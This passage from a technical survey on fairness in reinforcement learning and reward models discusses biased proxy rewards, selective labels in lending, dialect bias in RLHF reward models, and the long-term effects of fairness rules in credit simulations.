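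The learning algorithm is PCN, one of the baselines in the welfare experiments. Its network takes a target total for each objective as input and learns from earlier episodes which actions led to such totals.

FAReL also measures fairness between individuals in two ways. One checks, for every pair of people, whether the difference in their chances matches the difference in their features, excluding protected attributes. The other compares each decision with the decisions for the five most similar people.

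In the hiring test, the agent built a team of 100 from up to 1,000 simulated applicants based on Belgian population statistics. The table shows how far policies trained for a single objective fell short of a perfect score, so smaller numbers are better. The ranges cover the representative policies in the paper's appendix.

| Trained for | Performance | Parity between men and women | Individuals, all pairs | Individuals, five nearest |
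|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0–5 | 1.1–8.2 | 119–135 | 83–92 |
| Parity between men and women | 34–42 | 0.3–0.4 | 53–144 | 53–89 |
| Individuals, all pairs | 32–42 | 1.1–9.0 | 31–37 | 51–84 |
| Individuals, five nearest | 30–35 | 0.1–1.2 | 102–112 | 0.2–3.0 |

The table shows that policies could score very differently on group and individual fairness. One policy with near-perfect parity between men and women treated individuals less consistently, on the all-pairs measure, than any policy trained for performance. Training for that measure left gaps between men and women as large as those of the performance policies. Policies that were nearly perfect on one of the two individual measures also did badly on the other.

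A firm can satisfy parity while treating equally qualified applicants unequally. Suppose it has four equally large groups of equally qualified applicants and hires all the Belgian women and foreign men but none of the Belgian men or foreign women. It hires half of each sex and half of each nationality, so it passes both parity tests. Conversely, a firm that treats people with equal experience alike will hire fewer women if women in its pool have less experience.

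Cimpean and colleagues describe the loss of performance in their multi-objective policies as minor. Their performance figures appear to be shortfalls from a best return of 46.5. If so, the best performer among the 40 representative policies for the four main combinations of objectives lost 17.1, more than a third of that return. Some of the loss may have occurred because the learning task was harder, with one network having to learn many trade-offs in the same number of steps.

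They also added a bonus of 0.1 for men to the reward, as in the example about merit, and trained for performance, parity and individual fairness together. Group fairness stayed high, and individual fairness improved. But in a population with 70% men, five of the ten representative policies scored exactly 0 for parity, equal opportunity and consistency with the five nearest people. A policy that gives every applicant the same decision would produce those scores, so the result may not show that the agent learned to judge men and women fairly.

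In the fraud test, the agent decided which of up to 1,000 card payments a week needed extra authentication. About 10% of payments were fraudulent, and the rate differed between the two continents the agent had to treat fairly. Improving one group measure often improved the others in the hiring test, but the measures were less aligned here, as the conflict between fairness criteria under unequal base rates would suggest. Policies with similar performance differed widely in equal opportunity and in the share of checked payments that were fraudulent. Calculating fairness over a longer history improved the group measures, probably because the agent had more time to make up for earlier imbalances.

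The all-pairs measure also depended on the formula used to calculate similarity between payments. One formula gave the same policies noticeably different scores than two others did, so whoever chooses the formula partly decides which policies count as fair.

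## Rewards that measure the wrong thing

A fairness constraint compares groups by whatever the designer chose to measure. A hospital that wants to help its sickest patients may measure sickness by medical bills, and a bank can observe repayment only on the loans it has made. If the measure is less accurate for one group, a policy can satisfy the constraint exactly and still discriminate.

### How a biased measure passes a fairness test

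Write the reward for helping a person in group g as

measured reward = true benefit + e_g,

where e_g is the measure's average error for that group. Suppose a care programme has one free place. The place would be worth 5 to a patient in group a and 6 to a patient in group b, but the measure is 2 too low for group b. The measured rewards are 5 and 4, so the agent picks the patient who would benefit less. The ranking flips whenever the errors differ by more than the true benefits do, here 2 against 1. The 2017 rule against favouring actions with lower long-run value would even forbid giving the second patient the better chance.

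Equal opportunity can fail in the same way. Suppose 20 people in each group are seriously ill. All 20 in group a have high medical costs, but only 10 in group b do, because the others have trouble getting to a doctor. A policy that enrols 90% of the high-cost patients in each group and no one else satisfies equal opportunity if "qualified" means high-cost. But it enrols 90% of the seriously ill people in group a and only 45% of those in group b.

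Limiting the gap in average rewards between groups is no safer. In the opioid study, the reward was 7 minus the patient's self-reported risk. If one group reported its risk a point too low, that group would be a point worse off even when average rewards were equal.

### Medical costs as a measure of need

US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one that is widely used. They had access to its inputs, its scores and the outcome it predicted, along with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

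The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, excluding race, to predict a patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score was well calibrated as a prediction of costs. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, so Black patients tended to be sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for insured patients, and that distrust and doctors' biases also reduce spending on Black patients.

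They then simulated a correction that replaced white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This often-quoted figure overstates the increase a better measure would produce, because the simulation did not also bring in sicker white patients from below the threshold. The researchers also trained three new predictors in the same way on different outcomes, and these give a more realistic estimate. The table describes the top 3% of patients by each predictor's score.

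| Predictor trained on | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group nearly doubled between the first predictor and the last, although all three found patients with high costs and many conditions and any of them could have seemed a reasonable choice. Doctors' judgement hardly corrected the original bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

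The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it then tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, still without race as an input. The new index cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure, because patients who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. However, laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes and hypertension among Black patients at the same score. A harder problem is that extra care does not always help the sickest patients most. The hospital's real goal was the programme's effect on each patient, which none of these outcomes measures.

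The algorithm made one-shot predictions and did not learn from its own decisions. But a reinforcement learning agent rewarded for enrolling patients whose care turns out to be expensive would have the same incentive to pass over sick people with low medical bills.

### Cheap clicks and science careers

In the hospital case, the measure understated one group's need. In advertising, a reward can be accurate for the advertiser and still omit something that matters to the people who might see the ad.

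Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran a Facebook advertisement for information about STEM careers in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to men and women over 18. Men received 2.53 million impressions and women 1.98 million. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men received 45% more. Impressions are a rough measure of access to job information, and here they probably understate the gap because women who saw the advertisement tended to see it more often.

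Women saw the advertisement less often than men, which Lambrecht and Tucker attribute to price. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more per click to reach women, when the average suggested bid was 45 cents. Other advertisers compete for women's attention, perhaps because women make many household purchases. At one online retailer, women who clicked on an advertisement were more likely than men to put a product in their basket. Lack of interest does not explain the gap, since women clicked on 0.167% of impressions and men on 0.131%. The gap was also unrelated to women's education, employment or legal equality in each country.

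Suppose a click on an ad costs 10 cents from a man and 15 cents from a woman. A budget of $30 buys 300 clicks from men or 200 from women, so an agent rewarded for clicks per dollar spends everything on men. The reward has no term for sex, but it leads the agent to favor men because their clicks cost less. Publishing the algorithm's code would not reveal the problem, since it would show only an attempt to keep costs down.

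The evidence for this explanation is indirect because Lambrecht and Tucker could not observe the auctions. The price per click was about 12 cents for both sexes, which is compatible with their account because an advertiser with a single maximum bid would lose more of the expensive auctions for women. Smaller tests on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter also reached more men, although men's higher click rate on Instagram may have contributed there.

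An obvious remedy is to run separate campaigns for men and women, with a higher bid for women. Facebook rejected such a campaign because its rules against discrimination in employment advertising did not allow advertisers to exclude either sex.

### Learning from approved applicants only

A lender's reward can be accurate for every loan the lender makes and still contain no information about whether refused applicants would have repaid. Researchers therefore call repayment a selective label. Valdrighi and colleagues fill in the missing outcomes with a predictor, so they need to estimate how much the predictor overrates rejected applicants in each group. They do this using approved applicants, giving more weight to those who resemble the rejected ones.

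Suppose a group has 100 applicants with strong files and 100 with weak ones. The lender approves 80 of the strong and 20 of the weak. The predictor is right on average about strong files but overrates weak ones by 0.10. Among approved applicants, the average error is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02.

Rejected applicants are mostly weak, so each approved applicant gets a weight equal to the number rejected with that kind of file divided by the number approved. The weights are 20/80 = 0.25 for strong files and 80/20 = 4 for weak ones, which gives

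0.8 × 0.25 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.10 = 0.08,

the true error among rejected applicants.

This only works if the lender has approved some weak files. Valdrighi and colleagues assume overlap, meaning that anyone who might be rejected now had some chance of approval under an earlier policy. They also assume that the relation between files and repayment does not change over time, and that the recorded features and the group are the only factors relevant to repayment that affect approval. Loan officers who ask some applicants about their jobs would violate the last assumption.

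Their algorithm, SELLF, adds two terms to PPO. The first penalises the policy when the measured gap exceeds half the tolerance. The second penalises large weights, which make the estimate of the predictor's error unreliable. In the example, the average squared weight among approved applicants is 3.25. If the lender approved 60 strong and 40 weak files instead, the average would fall to about 1.17. The second term therefore pushes the lender to approve some applicants it would otherwise refuse, in order to learn about them.

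The researchers tested SELLF in three simulations based on real data, with a permitted gap of 0.05. The lending test measured equal opportunity. The bail test, which used COMPAS data, compared how often decisions were correct in each group. In the third test, a school chose students for a course that prepared them for a Brazilian national exam, and the gap was the difference in pass rates. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money. The table gives the true gap, followed by the agent's money.

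| Method | Lending | Bail | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no fairness term | 0.38 / 1,625 | 0.09 / 999 | 0.15 / 1,220 |
| POCAR, outcomes of approved people only | 0.37 / 1,627 | 0.06 / 839 | 0.14 / 1,203 |
| POCAR, everyone's outcomes | 0.05 / 1,157 | 0.08 / 920 | 0.12 / 1,069 |
| SELLF | 0.03 / 1,246 | 0.05 / 991 | 0.12 / 1,132 |

POCAR is an earlier method for long-term fairness. When it had data on only approved applicants in the lending test, its measured gap was always zero, so it behaved like plain PPO. SELLF did at least as well as the version of POCAR that had everyone's outcomes. The researchers also tested a variant of SELLF that always refused applicants with less than a 25% chance of approval, which violates the overlap assumption. Its gaps were 0.05 in the lending test, 0.02 in the bail test and 0.14 in the school test, and only the school gap exceeded the limit.

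Fairness greatly reduced the gain in the lending test, where SELLF gained 246 and PPO gained 625. In the bail test, no method gained anything, so an agent that released nobody would have kept more money than SELLF. No method met the limit in the school test, probably because a student's chance of passing depended mostly on where the student started.

Exploration can also hurt applicants, because some of the people whom the lender approves in order to learn about them will default.

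### Reward models and the groups they score

In many language models, the reward comes from a second model. Developers ask people to choose between two answers to the same prompt and train a reward model r to predict the choices:

P(a person prefers y to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They then train the language model to earn high scores without moving far from its original behaviour. The best policy for this goal is

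new probability ∝ original probability × exp(r/β),

where β sets how strongly the model is held to its original behaviour.

Suppose two answers have the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English, and the reward model scores the second 0.5 lower. If the original model was equally likely to give either, then at β = 0.25 the second answer's probability falls from 50% to 12%. This can happen without anyone deliberately preferring standard English, if the reward model's training data contained little else. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of bias against African American Language, found that the public preference datasets behind many reward models contain little text resembling it.

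*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared texts that differ in dialect but have the same meaning. Reward models gave higher scores to isolated words and word fragments found only in African American English than to those found only in standard English. When scoring complete reasoning texts, however, they penalised dialect by amounts that varied with the task and the model. A test of single words would therefore have missed the penalty, and a designer cannot correct it by adding a fixed amount to the score of every answer in the dialect.

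Other studies compare average scores between groups. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave eight reward models 2,000 research paper abstracts from each of eight disciplines. They treated disciplines as occupational groups and assumed that expert-written abstracts are equally good in every discipline. Every model's average scores differed significantly between disciplines, and in each model at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines differed.

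These differences are weak evidence of discrimination, because disciplines are not protected attributes and their abstracts may differ in quality. More importantly, training compares answers to the same prompt. If a reward model adds 3 points to every answer to an economics prompt, those points cancel in both formulas above, and the language model learns the same behaviour.

Song and colleagues also conclude that the best reward models are the fairest, because the two top-ranked models had the smallest gaps relative to their average scores (12.5% and 9.8%). But a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so adding a constant to all its scores would change this percentage without changing how it ranks responses. The study's other measure compares differences between disciplines with the variation within them, and by that measure the top-ranked model was the second worst of the eight.

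*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) presents two training methods that distribute rewards more evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness data, and across several kinds of social bias, with no significant loss of performance. Here too, more even scores matter only if they change which answer to a prompt scores highest.

### Fairness Aware Reward Optimization

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, put the constraint into the training of the reward model itself. Their method, FARO, minimises the usual prediction loss subject to

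|qᵢ − qⱼ| ≤ τ for every pair of groups i and j,

where qᵢ is the average probability that the reward model gives to the answer people actually preferred, among comparisons from group i. If that probability averages 0.80 for one group and 0.70 for another, the gap is 0.10. As in a constrained MDP, the algorithm learns a multiplier for each limit during training. It compares every group with one reference group, so nine groups need eight comparisons instead of 36. The price is that two groups which each differ from the reference by 0.02 may differ from each other by 0.04.

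Choi and colleagues call this version demographic parity. A second version, which they call counterfactual fairness, requires parity among people who share a permitted attribute such as age. It does not use a causal model, so it is closer to conditional demographic parity. The third, equalised odds, compares groups separately for cases where the reward model ranks the answers correctly and for cases where it doesn't.

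All three versions require the model to match recorded preferences equally well across groups, but none measures whether those preferences were fair. If annotators consistently preferred answers that stereotype one group, a reward model that learned the stereotype perfectly would satisfy all three, much as the hospital's score passed a calibration test on costs.

The method comes with a certificate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap exceeds the chosen tolerance by no more than about

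ρ + R/√T + √(log(1/δ)/n),

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. Here ρ is the error left in each round of fitting, R is the cap on the multipliers, T is the number of rounds and n is the size of the smallest group. Halving the last term takes four times as much data from that group. The proof averages the models from all rounds and relies on convexity, which neural networks lack, so the certificate does not strictly cover the models in the experiments.

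Choi and colleagues also state a theorem that training a language model on the fair reward gives a policy at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small slack. The proof assumes that a smaller gap in the reward always produces a smaller gap in the policy. A counterexample is easy to find if policy fairness means an equal chance of giving the preferred answer.

Suppose β = 1, and the original language model gives the preferred answer with odds of 1 to 1 on prompts from group a and 4 to 1 on prompts from group b. A fair reward model that favours the preferred answer by 4 to 1 in both groups multiplies these odds by 4, so the trained model gives the preferred answer 80% of the time for group a and 94% for group b. An unfair reward model that favours it by 8 to 1 for group a and 2 to 1 for group b would produce odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, for both. Whether a fair reward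 model produces a fair language model therefore depends on the bias the original model already has, which a constraint on the reward alone does not account for.

The experiments don't settle the matter, because Choi and colleagues never used the fair reward to train a language model. They trained reward models on PRISM, a set of human preferences with demographic information, starting from three small language models. They then used the reward models to answer multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. The table gives bias scores (lower is better) on ambiguous questions, where the right answer is "unknown".

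| Starting model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Parity within permitted groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in every case, and accuracy on these questions changed by less than 1.5 percentage points except with Phi-3-Mini, where it rose by 2 to 4 points. In a second test, the reward model chose among ten sampled replies to prompts that mention demographic groups. Toxicity relative to replies taken directly from the model dropped sharply for Gemma, from a ratio of 0.71 to between 0.19 and 0.46, but only slightly for the other two.

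The baseline in the BBQ test is the original language model, not an ordinary reward model trained on the same PRISM preferences. The preference data alone might explain some of the improvement. The three versions of FARO share the same data, so the differences between their results suggest that the choice of constraint had some effect.

### What a designer can check before training

A designer can apply Obermeyer and colleagues' main test without a new algorithm, by comparing people from different groups who have the same measured reward on another measure of the goal, preferably from a different source. A hospital could use blood tests instead of bills, for example. The designer can also train simple predictors on several plausible rewards and see whom each would select. If the predictors perform about equally well but select very different groups of people, someone responsible for the programme's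 purpose, not only an engineer, should choose the reward.

When a reward includes a cost, the designer should look up that cost for each group. Lambrecht and Tucker found that Facebook's advertising platform suggested higher bids for women, but an advertiser targeting both sexes saw only the average.

A lender can check its records for each group to see how many applicants it approved of the kind it usually refuses. In the lending example, the 20 approved applicants with weak files each had a weight of 4. If only one had been approved, that person's weight would have been 99, and their repayment or default would have determined almost the whole estimate. The lender would then need more approvals of this kind before it could trust the measured gap.

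The most direct way to check a reward model is to write pairs of answers to the same prompt that differ only in dialect or in the group they mention, and compare their scores. These should be full answers of the kind the language model will produce, given Yang's results for isolated words. The designer can then calculate, before training, how much a score difference would change the model's behaviour. At β = 0.25, a difference of 0.1 would move two equally likely answers to probabilities of 60% and 40%, and at β = 0.05 it would move them to 88% and 12%.

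## How decisions change the population they are made about

Even a lender with an accurate reward function and complete records can harm the group it wants to help, because a borrower who defaults may struggle to get credit again for years.

### One round of lending

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a single round of lending. Each applicant has a credit score, and the probability of repayment, ρ, rises with the score. In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points to the score and default takes away 150, so a loan changes the borrower's score on average by

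75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150.

The average change in a borrower's score is zero when the repayment probability ρ is 2/3. A borrower who repays with probability 0.6 loses 15 points on average. A refused applicant's score stays the same.

If a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 4, the bank breaks even when the probability of repayment, ρ, is 0.8. A loan raises the borrower's expected score whenever ρ is above 2/3, so a profit-maximising bank makes only loans that raise expected scores but refuses some that would also raise them. Liu and colleagues prove that such a bank never lowers a group's average score as long as the bank's break-even probability is above the borrower's. A fairness rule can help a group by leading the bank to approve people with ρ between 2/3 and 0.8, but it does harm if it pushes the bank too far below 2/3.

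Suppose 20% of applicants in group A, the disadvantaged group, repay with probability 0.9, 20% with probability 0.7 and 60% with probability 0.5. In group B, 80% repay with probability 0.9 and 20% with probability 0.5. Without a fairness rule, the bank approves 20% of group A and 80% of group B, and group A's average score rises by 0.2 × 52.5 = 10.5 points. If the bank also approved the people in group A at 0.7, the rise would be 12 points. Any further loans would go to people at 0.5, who lose 37.5 points each on average, and the group's average score would fall below its starting level if the bank approved more than 72% of the group.

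The bank's approval rate for group A depends on the group's share of all applicants, because the bank satisfies the rule in whatever way costs it least. The table shows that approval rate and the change in the group's average score.

| Group A's share of applicants | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80%, −3.0 | 85%, −4.8 |
| 22% | 80%, −3.0 | 40%, +12.0 |
| 40% | 40%, +12.0 | 40%, +12.0 |
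| 60% | 20%, +10.5 | 20%, +10.5 |

When group A is small, bad loans to its members cost the bank less than giving up good loans to group B, so both rules lead the bank to make bad loans that harm group A. When group A is the majority, the rules don't help it, because the bank satisfies them by refusing most of group B. When group A is 22% of the population, demographic parity harms it and equal opportunity helps it, but Liu and colleagues also found settings where the reverse is true. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the bank already approves a larger share of the people who would repay in that group than in the other.

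Liu and colleagues ran their simulations on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black applicants, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation did not. When a default cost ten times as much, neither fairness rule lowered it. The bank then breaks even only at a repayment probability of ρ = 10/11, so it approves fewer white applicants, and matching their approval rate requires fewer risky loans to Black applicants. Fairness rules are also more likely to help if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays, since it would otherwise lend that group too little.

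### Many rounds and other assumptions

Google's ML-fairness-gym, a set of simulated environments, runs this lending model for many rounds. Srinivasan (2020) uses it to compare a profit-maximising lender with one that must satisfy equal opportunity in every round. The second lender gave the disadvantaged group more loans but left a wider gap in credit scores between the groups, so which lender is fairer depends on whether loans or scores matter more.

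It also depends on the numbers the researcher puts into the simulation. If repayment added 150 points and default subtracted only 75, borrowers would gain on average whenever ρ exceeded 1/3. In the top row of the table, demographic parity would then raise group A's average by 57 points instead of lowering it by 3, and a bank without a rule would raise it by 25.5.

What happens to refused applicants matters just as much. In most of the simulations in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), applicants lose 50 points after a refusal. With this loss and the original values for repayment and default, demographic parity lowers group A's average in the top row by 13 points, compared with 29.5 points under no rule, so the same loans that looked harmful are now the better option for the group.

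People may also leave the applicant pool. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates applicants who can stop applying after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers. In the simulation, a lender without fairness constraints appeared to become fairer because of survivorship bias. For example, if a lender wrongly refuses 30 of 100 qualified people in one group and 10 of 100 in the other, and all 40 give up, it can approve every qualified person who applies the next year without changing its policy, and the measured gap falls to zero.

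### Targets for future states

Since equal decisions can lead to unequal outcomes later, a designer can define the fairness target in terms of the future state. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the policy that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score within a fixed limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, the bank would approve 40% of group A, at a cost of 0.1 per member of the group, and leave its treatment of group B unchanged. The target depends only on group A's scores, so the bank cannot meet it by making group B worse off.

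Jabbari and Wang's limit on the gap in average scores is another target of this kind. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* instead proposes qualification gain parity, which requires both groups to gain the same amount on average over the whole process. If group A's average starts at 550 and group B's at 650, and both rise by 20, qualification gain parity holds but the gap is still 100 points. To meet a limit on the gap, a lender would have to help group A catch up or let group B's scores fall.

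Two groups can also have the same average score but very different distributions. Suppose everyone in one group has a score of 600, while half of the other group has 500 and half has 700. A lender with a cut-off of 650 approves nobody in the first group and half of the second. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average amount by which scores would have to move to make the two distributions identical, which is 100 points in this example.

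They prove that if this distance is small, any decision rule that changes gradually with the score has a small gap in approval rates. This result does not cover a cut-off, because the decision changes abruptly at one score. If everyone in one group scores 649 and everyone in the other scores 651, the distance is only 2 points, but a cut-off of 650 still approves one group and refuses the other.

### An algorithm for both kinds of fairness

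Hu and colleagues' algorithm, F-PPO, pursues equal opportunity now and similar score distributions later. It modifies PPO in two places.

For short-term fairness, the algorithm sometimes overturns the policy's decision. The policy picks an action for an applicant, for example approval when approval has probability 0.55 and refusal has probability 0.45. The algorithm calculates the equal-opportunity gap over a sliding window of 300 steps, once with the chosen action and once with the alternative. If the alternative gives a smaller gap and the two probabilities differ by less than a threshold τ, the algorithm switches the action. With τ = 0.2, it could switch this decision but not one that the policy makes with probability 0.9. PPO then learns from the switched action as if the policy had chosen it.

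The limit on switching is meant to protect the lender's profit, but it hardly does so by the end of training. In the lending test, τ is zero for the first 17 rounds of training and then follows

τ = 1 − 0.985^(i − 17),

where i is the number of the round. By round 350, τ is above 0.99, so the algorithm can overturn even a decision that the policy makes with probability 0.99.

To encourage long-term fairness, the algorithm changes the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average. If the short-term gap is at most 0.05, the algorithm adds a bonus whenever the distance between the groups' score distributions shrinks. If the gap is larger, it subtracts a penalty whenever the distance grows. Otherwise, the advantage is unchanged. For example, if the distance falls from 1.00 to 0.98, the bonus is 0.02 when the short-term gap is 0.03 and zero when the gap is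 0.08.

In the lending simulation, F-PPO and an earlier method, A-PPO, both kept the short-term gap below 0.1. The distance between the score distributions was smaller under F-PPO than under any other method and kept shrinking, while under A-PPO it grew over time. All the methods earned similar rewards. When the researchers removed the switching step from F-PPO, the long-term part alone could not guarantee short-term fairness.

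In this simulation, a repaid loan moves a small part of the group's score distribution up one level and a default moves a part down, so the results do not track individual borrowers. The distance between the two groups' scores also does not show whether the disadvantaged group's scores rose or the other group's fell. Outside a simulator, measuring equal opportunity would require knowing which refused applicants would have repaid.

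### Tracing a long-run gap to its causes

A gap between groups can persist because the lender treats them differently, because the same loan does less for one group, or because one group started with weaker finances. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, use a causal model to separate these sources. They define the well-being gap as the difference in expected return if everyone belonged to group 1 instead of group 0. It is the discounted sum of the reward gaps at each step, and each reward gap splits into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is

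Σ (E[R | group 1, s, a] − E[R | group 0, s, a]) × P(s, a | group 0),

with the sum taken over all states s and actions a. It measures how much more group 0 would receive if its states and the lender's decisions stayed the same but the environment rewarded it like group 1. The indirect part is the rest of the gap.

Suppose 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 have strong files. The lender refuses all weak files, and it approves 75% of strong files in group 0 and all of them in group 1. A loan is worth 8 to a borrower in group 0 and 10 to one in group 1, perhaps because shops and landlords treat the two groups differently. The average benefit is 0.4 × 0.75 × 8 = 2.4 in group 0 and 0.6 × 10 = 6 in group 1. The table removes these differences one at a time.

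| What group 0 now shares with group 1 | Average benefit in group 0 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 | |
| Value of a loan | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Approval rate for strong files | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of strong files | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The direct part is 0.6 and the indirect part is 3.0. Deng and colleagues' formula does not split the indirect part between the lender's decisions and inherited differences, and no split is obviously right. If the share of strong files changed before the approval rate did, each change would add 1.5.

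Deng and colleagues define dynamics fairness to settle who is responsible for a gap in well-being between groups. An environment satisfies it if the protected attribute does not directly affect the reward or the next state. Two people in the same state who receive the same decision then have the same prospects, whatever their group. If the environment satisfies dynamics fairness and the groups start in the same state, any gap between them comes from the decisions.

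An analyst can test for dynamics fairness by estimating the average direct effects on the reward and on the next state. If either average is not zero, the environment violates dynamics fairness. Averages of zero do not prove that the environment is fair, since an advantage for some members of a group can cancel a disadvantage for others. The estimates also assume that the state includes every common cause of the measured variables. If job security differs between the groups and the files omit it, its effect will look like unfairness in the environment.

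The next state needs a separate fairness test because the effect of an unfair transition later looks like a difference the groups already had. If repayment raises credit scores less in one group, that group starts the next round with lower scores, and the reward formula counts the effect of those scores as indirect. The direct part of the reward gap can therefore understate how much the environment contributes.

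*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* instead divides the gap in qualification gains into the immediate effect of the policy's decisions, their delayed effect through later states, and an effect due only to the environment. The baseline is a policy that never gives anyone the favourable decision. If one group's scores would rise faster than the other's even if nobody received a loan, the lender's policy did not cause that part of the gap.

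Deng and colleagues argue that an unfair environment justifies compensation. If a loan is worth 8 to one group and 10 to the other, approving similar groups equally leaves a gap that only more loans or better terms for the first group can close. If the environment is fair, the lender should minimize differences in treatment. Their algorithm, InsightFair, runs the test during training and allows different treatment when it detects a violation. In a simulation where an agent divided resources between two groups, InsightFair greatly reduced the well-being gap and earned slightly less than an algorithm without fairness constraints. A version that required equal states also reduced the gap, but partly by making the advantaged group worse off.

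### What fairness costs over time

Jabbari and Wang show that fairness can cost a lender almost all its profit in a single round, but not when lending continues for enough rounds. They reason that people whose scores rise on average with each loan will eventually reach the top score if the lender keeps lending to them. The lender loses money on some of them at first but then earns the maximum from all of them, so the early losses eventually become negligible.

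Luck complicates this argument, since a few early defaults can push someone below the score at which further loans help. The proof avoids this by assuming that borrowers very rarely default. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the advantaged group is ahead by 5 points, the chance of default must be below 5% divided by a large constant. At a 5% risk, a loan loses money only if a default costs more than 19 times what repayment earns, so the theorem excludes most loans on which fairness and profit conflict. A second version of the theorem drops the assumption that defaults are rare but lets the lender make many loans to each person before the score changes. If repayment adds 1 point and default subtracts 2, that means about 70 loans per person per round over 100 rounds.

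Neither version closes the gap completely, because the lender never lends to people whom a loan would probably harm. Suppose these people make up 10% of one group and 30% of the other and have an average score of 40. When everyone else has reached 100, the group averages are 94 and 82. The theorems therefore apply only when the permitted gap is large enough.

In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, lending to everyone who was expected to gain from a loan reduced the gap and earned more in total than maximising immediate profit. It also earned more than two policies that explicitly limited the gap. The repayment probabilities did not meet one of the theorem's assumptions, which suggests that the result holds more broadly than the proof shows.

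Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether a lender that chooses a policy from past data gives fairness too little weight. They compare policies by how each performs on the population that results from using it. As in the two-month lending example at the start, a loan that earns nothing today can pay off later if repayment makes the applicant a better risk.

They prove that when this holds for disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point, and fairness means lowering the rejection rate of the worst-off group, a small weight on fairness is never the best choice. Some larger weight gives a fairer result without costing the lender more in the next round, or costs the lender less without being less fair. The table gives the smallest weight that no larger weight improves on in this way, in simulations with the 2003 credit scores. Weights run from 0 (profit only) to 1 (fairness only), and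 a default in the simulations always lowers the score by 150.

| Points gained by repaying | Smallest defensible weight | Cut-off for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. The cut-off for white applicants stayed the same throughout.

The comparison covers only the round after deployment, so it omits the lender's first-round losses on the extra loans. Those losses are almost zero for applicants just below the break-even point, but they could matter at a cut-off of 550. A lender that planned two rounds ahead would also approve many of these applicants for profit alone, so the result is partly due to the lender's short-sightedness.

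The definition of fairness matters too. When the lender had to close the gap in rejection rates, it also raised the cut-off for white applicants, up to 700 when the weight on fairness was about 0.4. The loss on white applicants, the larger group, outweighed the gain on Black applicants, so the lender did best with no weight on fairness.

Valdrighi and colleagues also show that a lender's improvement can come from harming borrowers. In one simulation, scores could fall after a default but never rise. A lender that measured its success by accuracy did better as it approved more Black applicants who then defaulted, because their scores fell and it could correctly refuse them the next time. A lender that counted profits and losses on its loans did not improve.

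According to both 2026 papers, looking at a single round overstates the conflict between fairness and profit, because people just below the lender's break-even point can become good customers. This also fits the 2018 model, where extra loans help as long as most of the borrowers repay often enough. Jabbari and Wang add up profit over all rounds, including the early losses, while Valdrighi and colleagues look only at the next round.

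### Evidence outside simulation

The credit data in these studies show how often people with a given score repaid in 2003, but not how a loan affected anyone's later score, so the researchers chose the score gains and losses themselves. Testing lending policies on real applicants could supply this information, but Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, consider such online learning often unfeasible outside a simulator.

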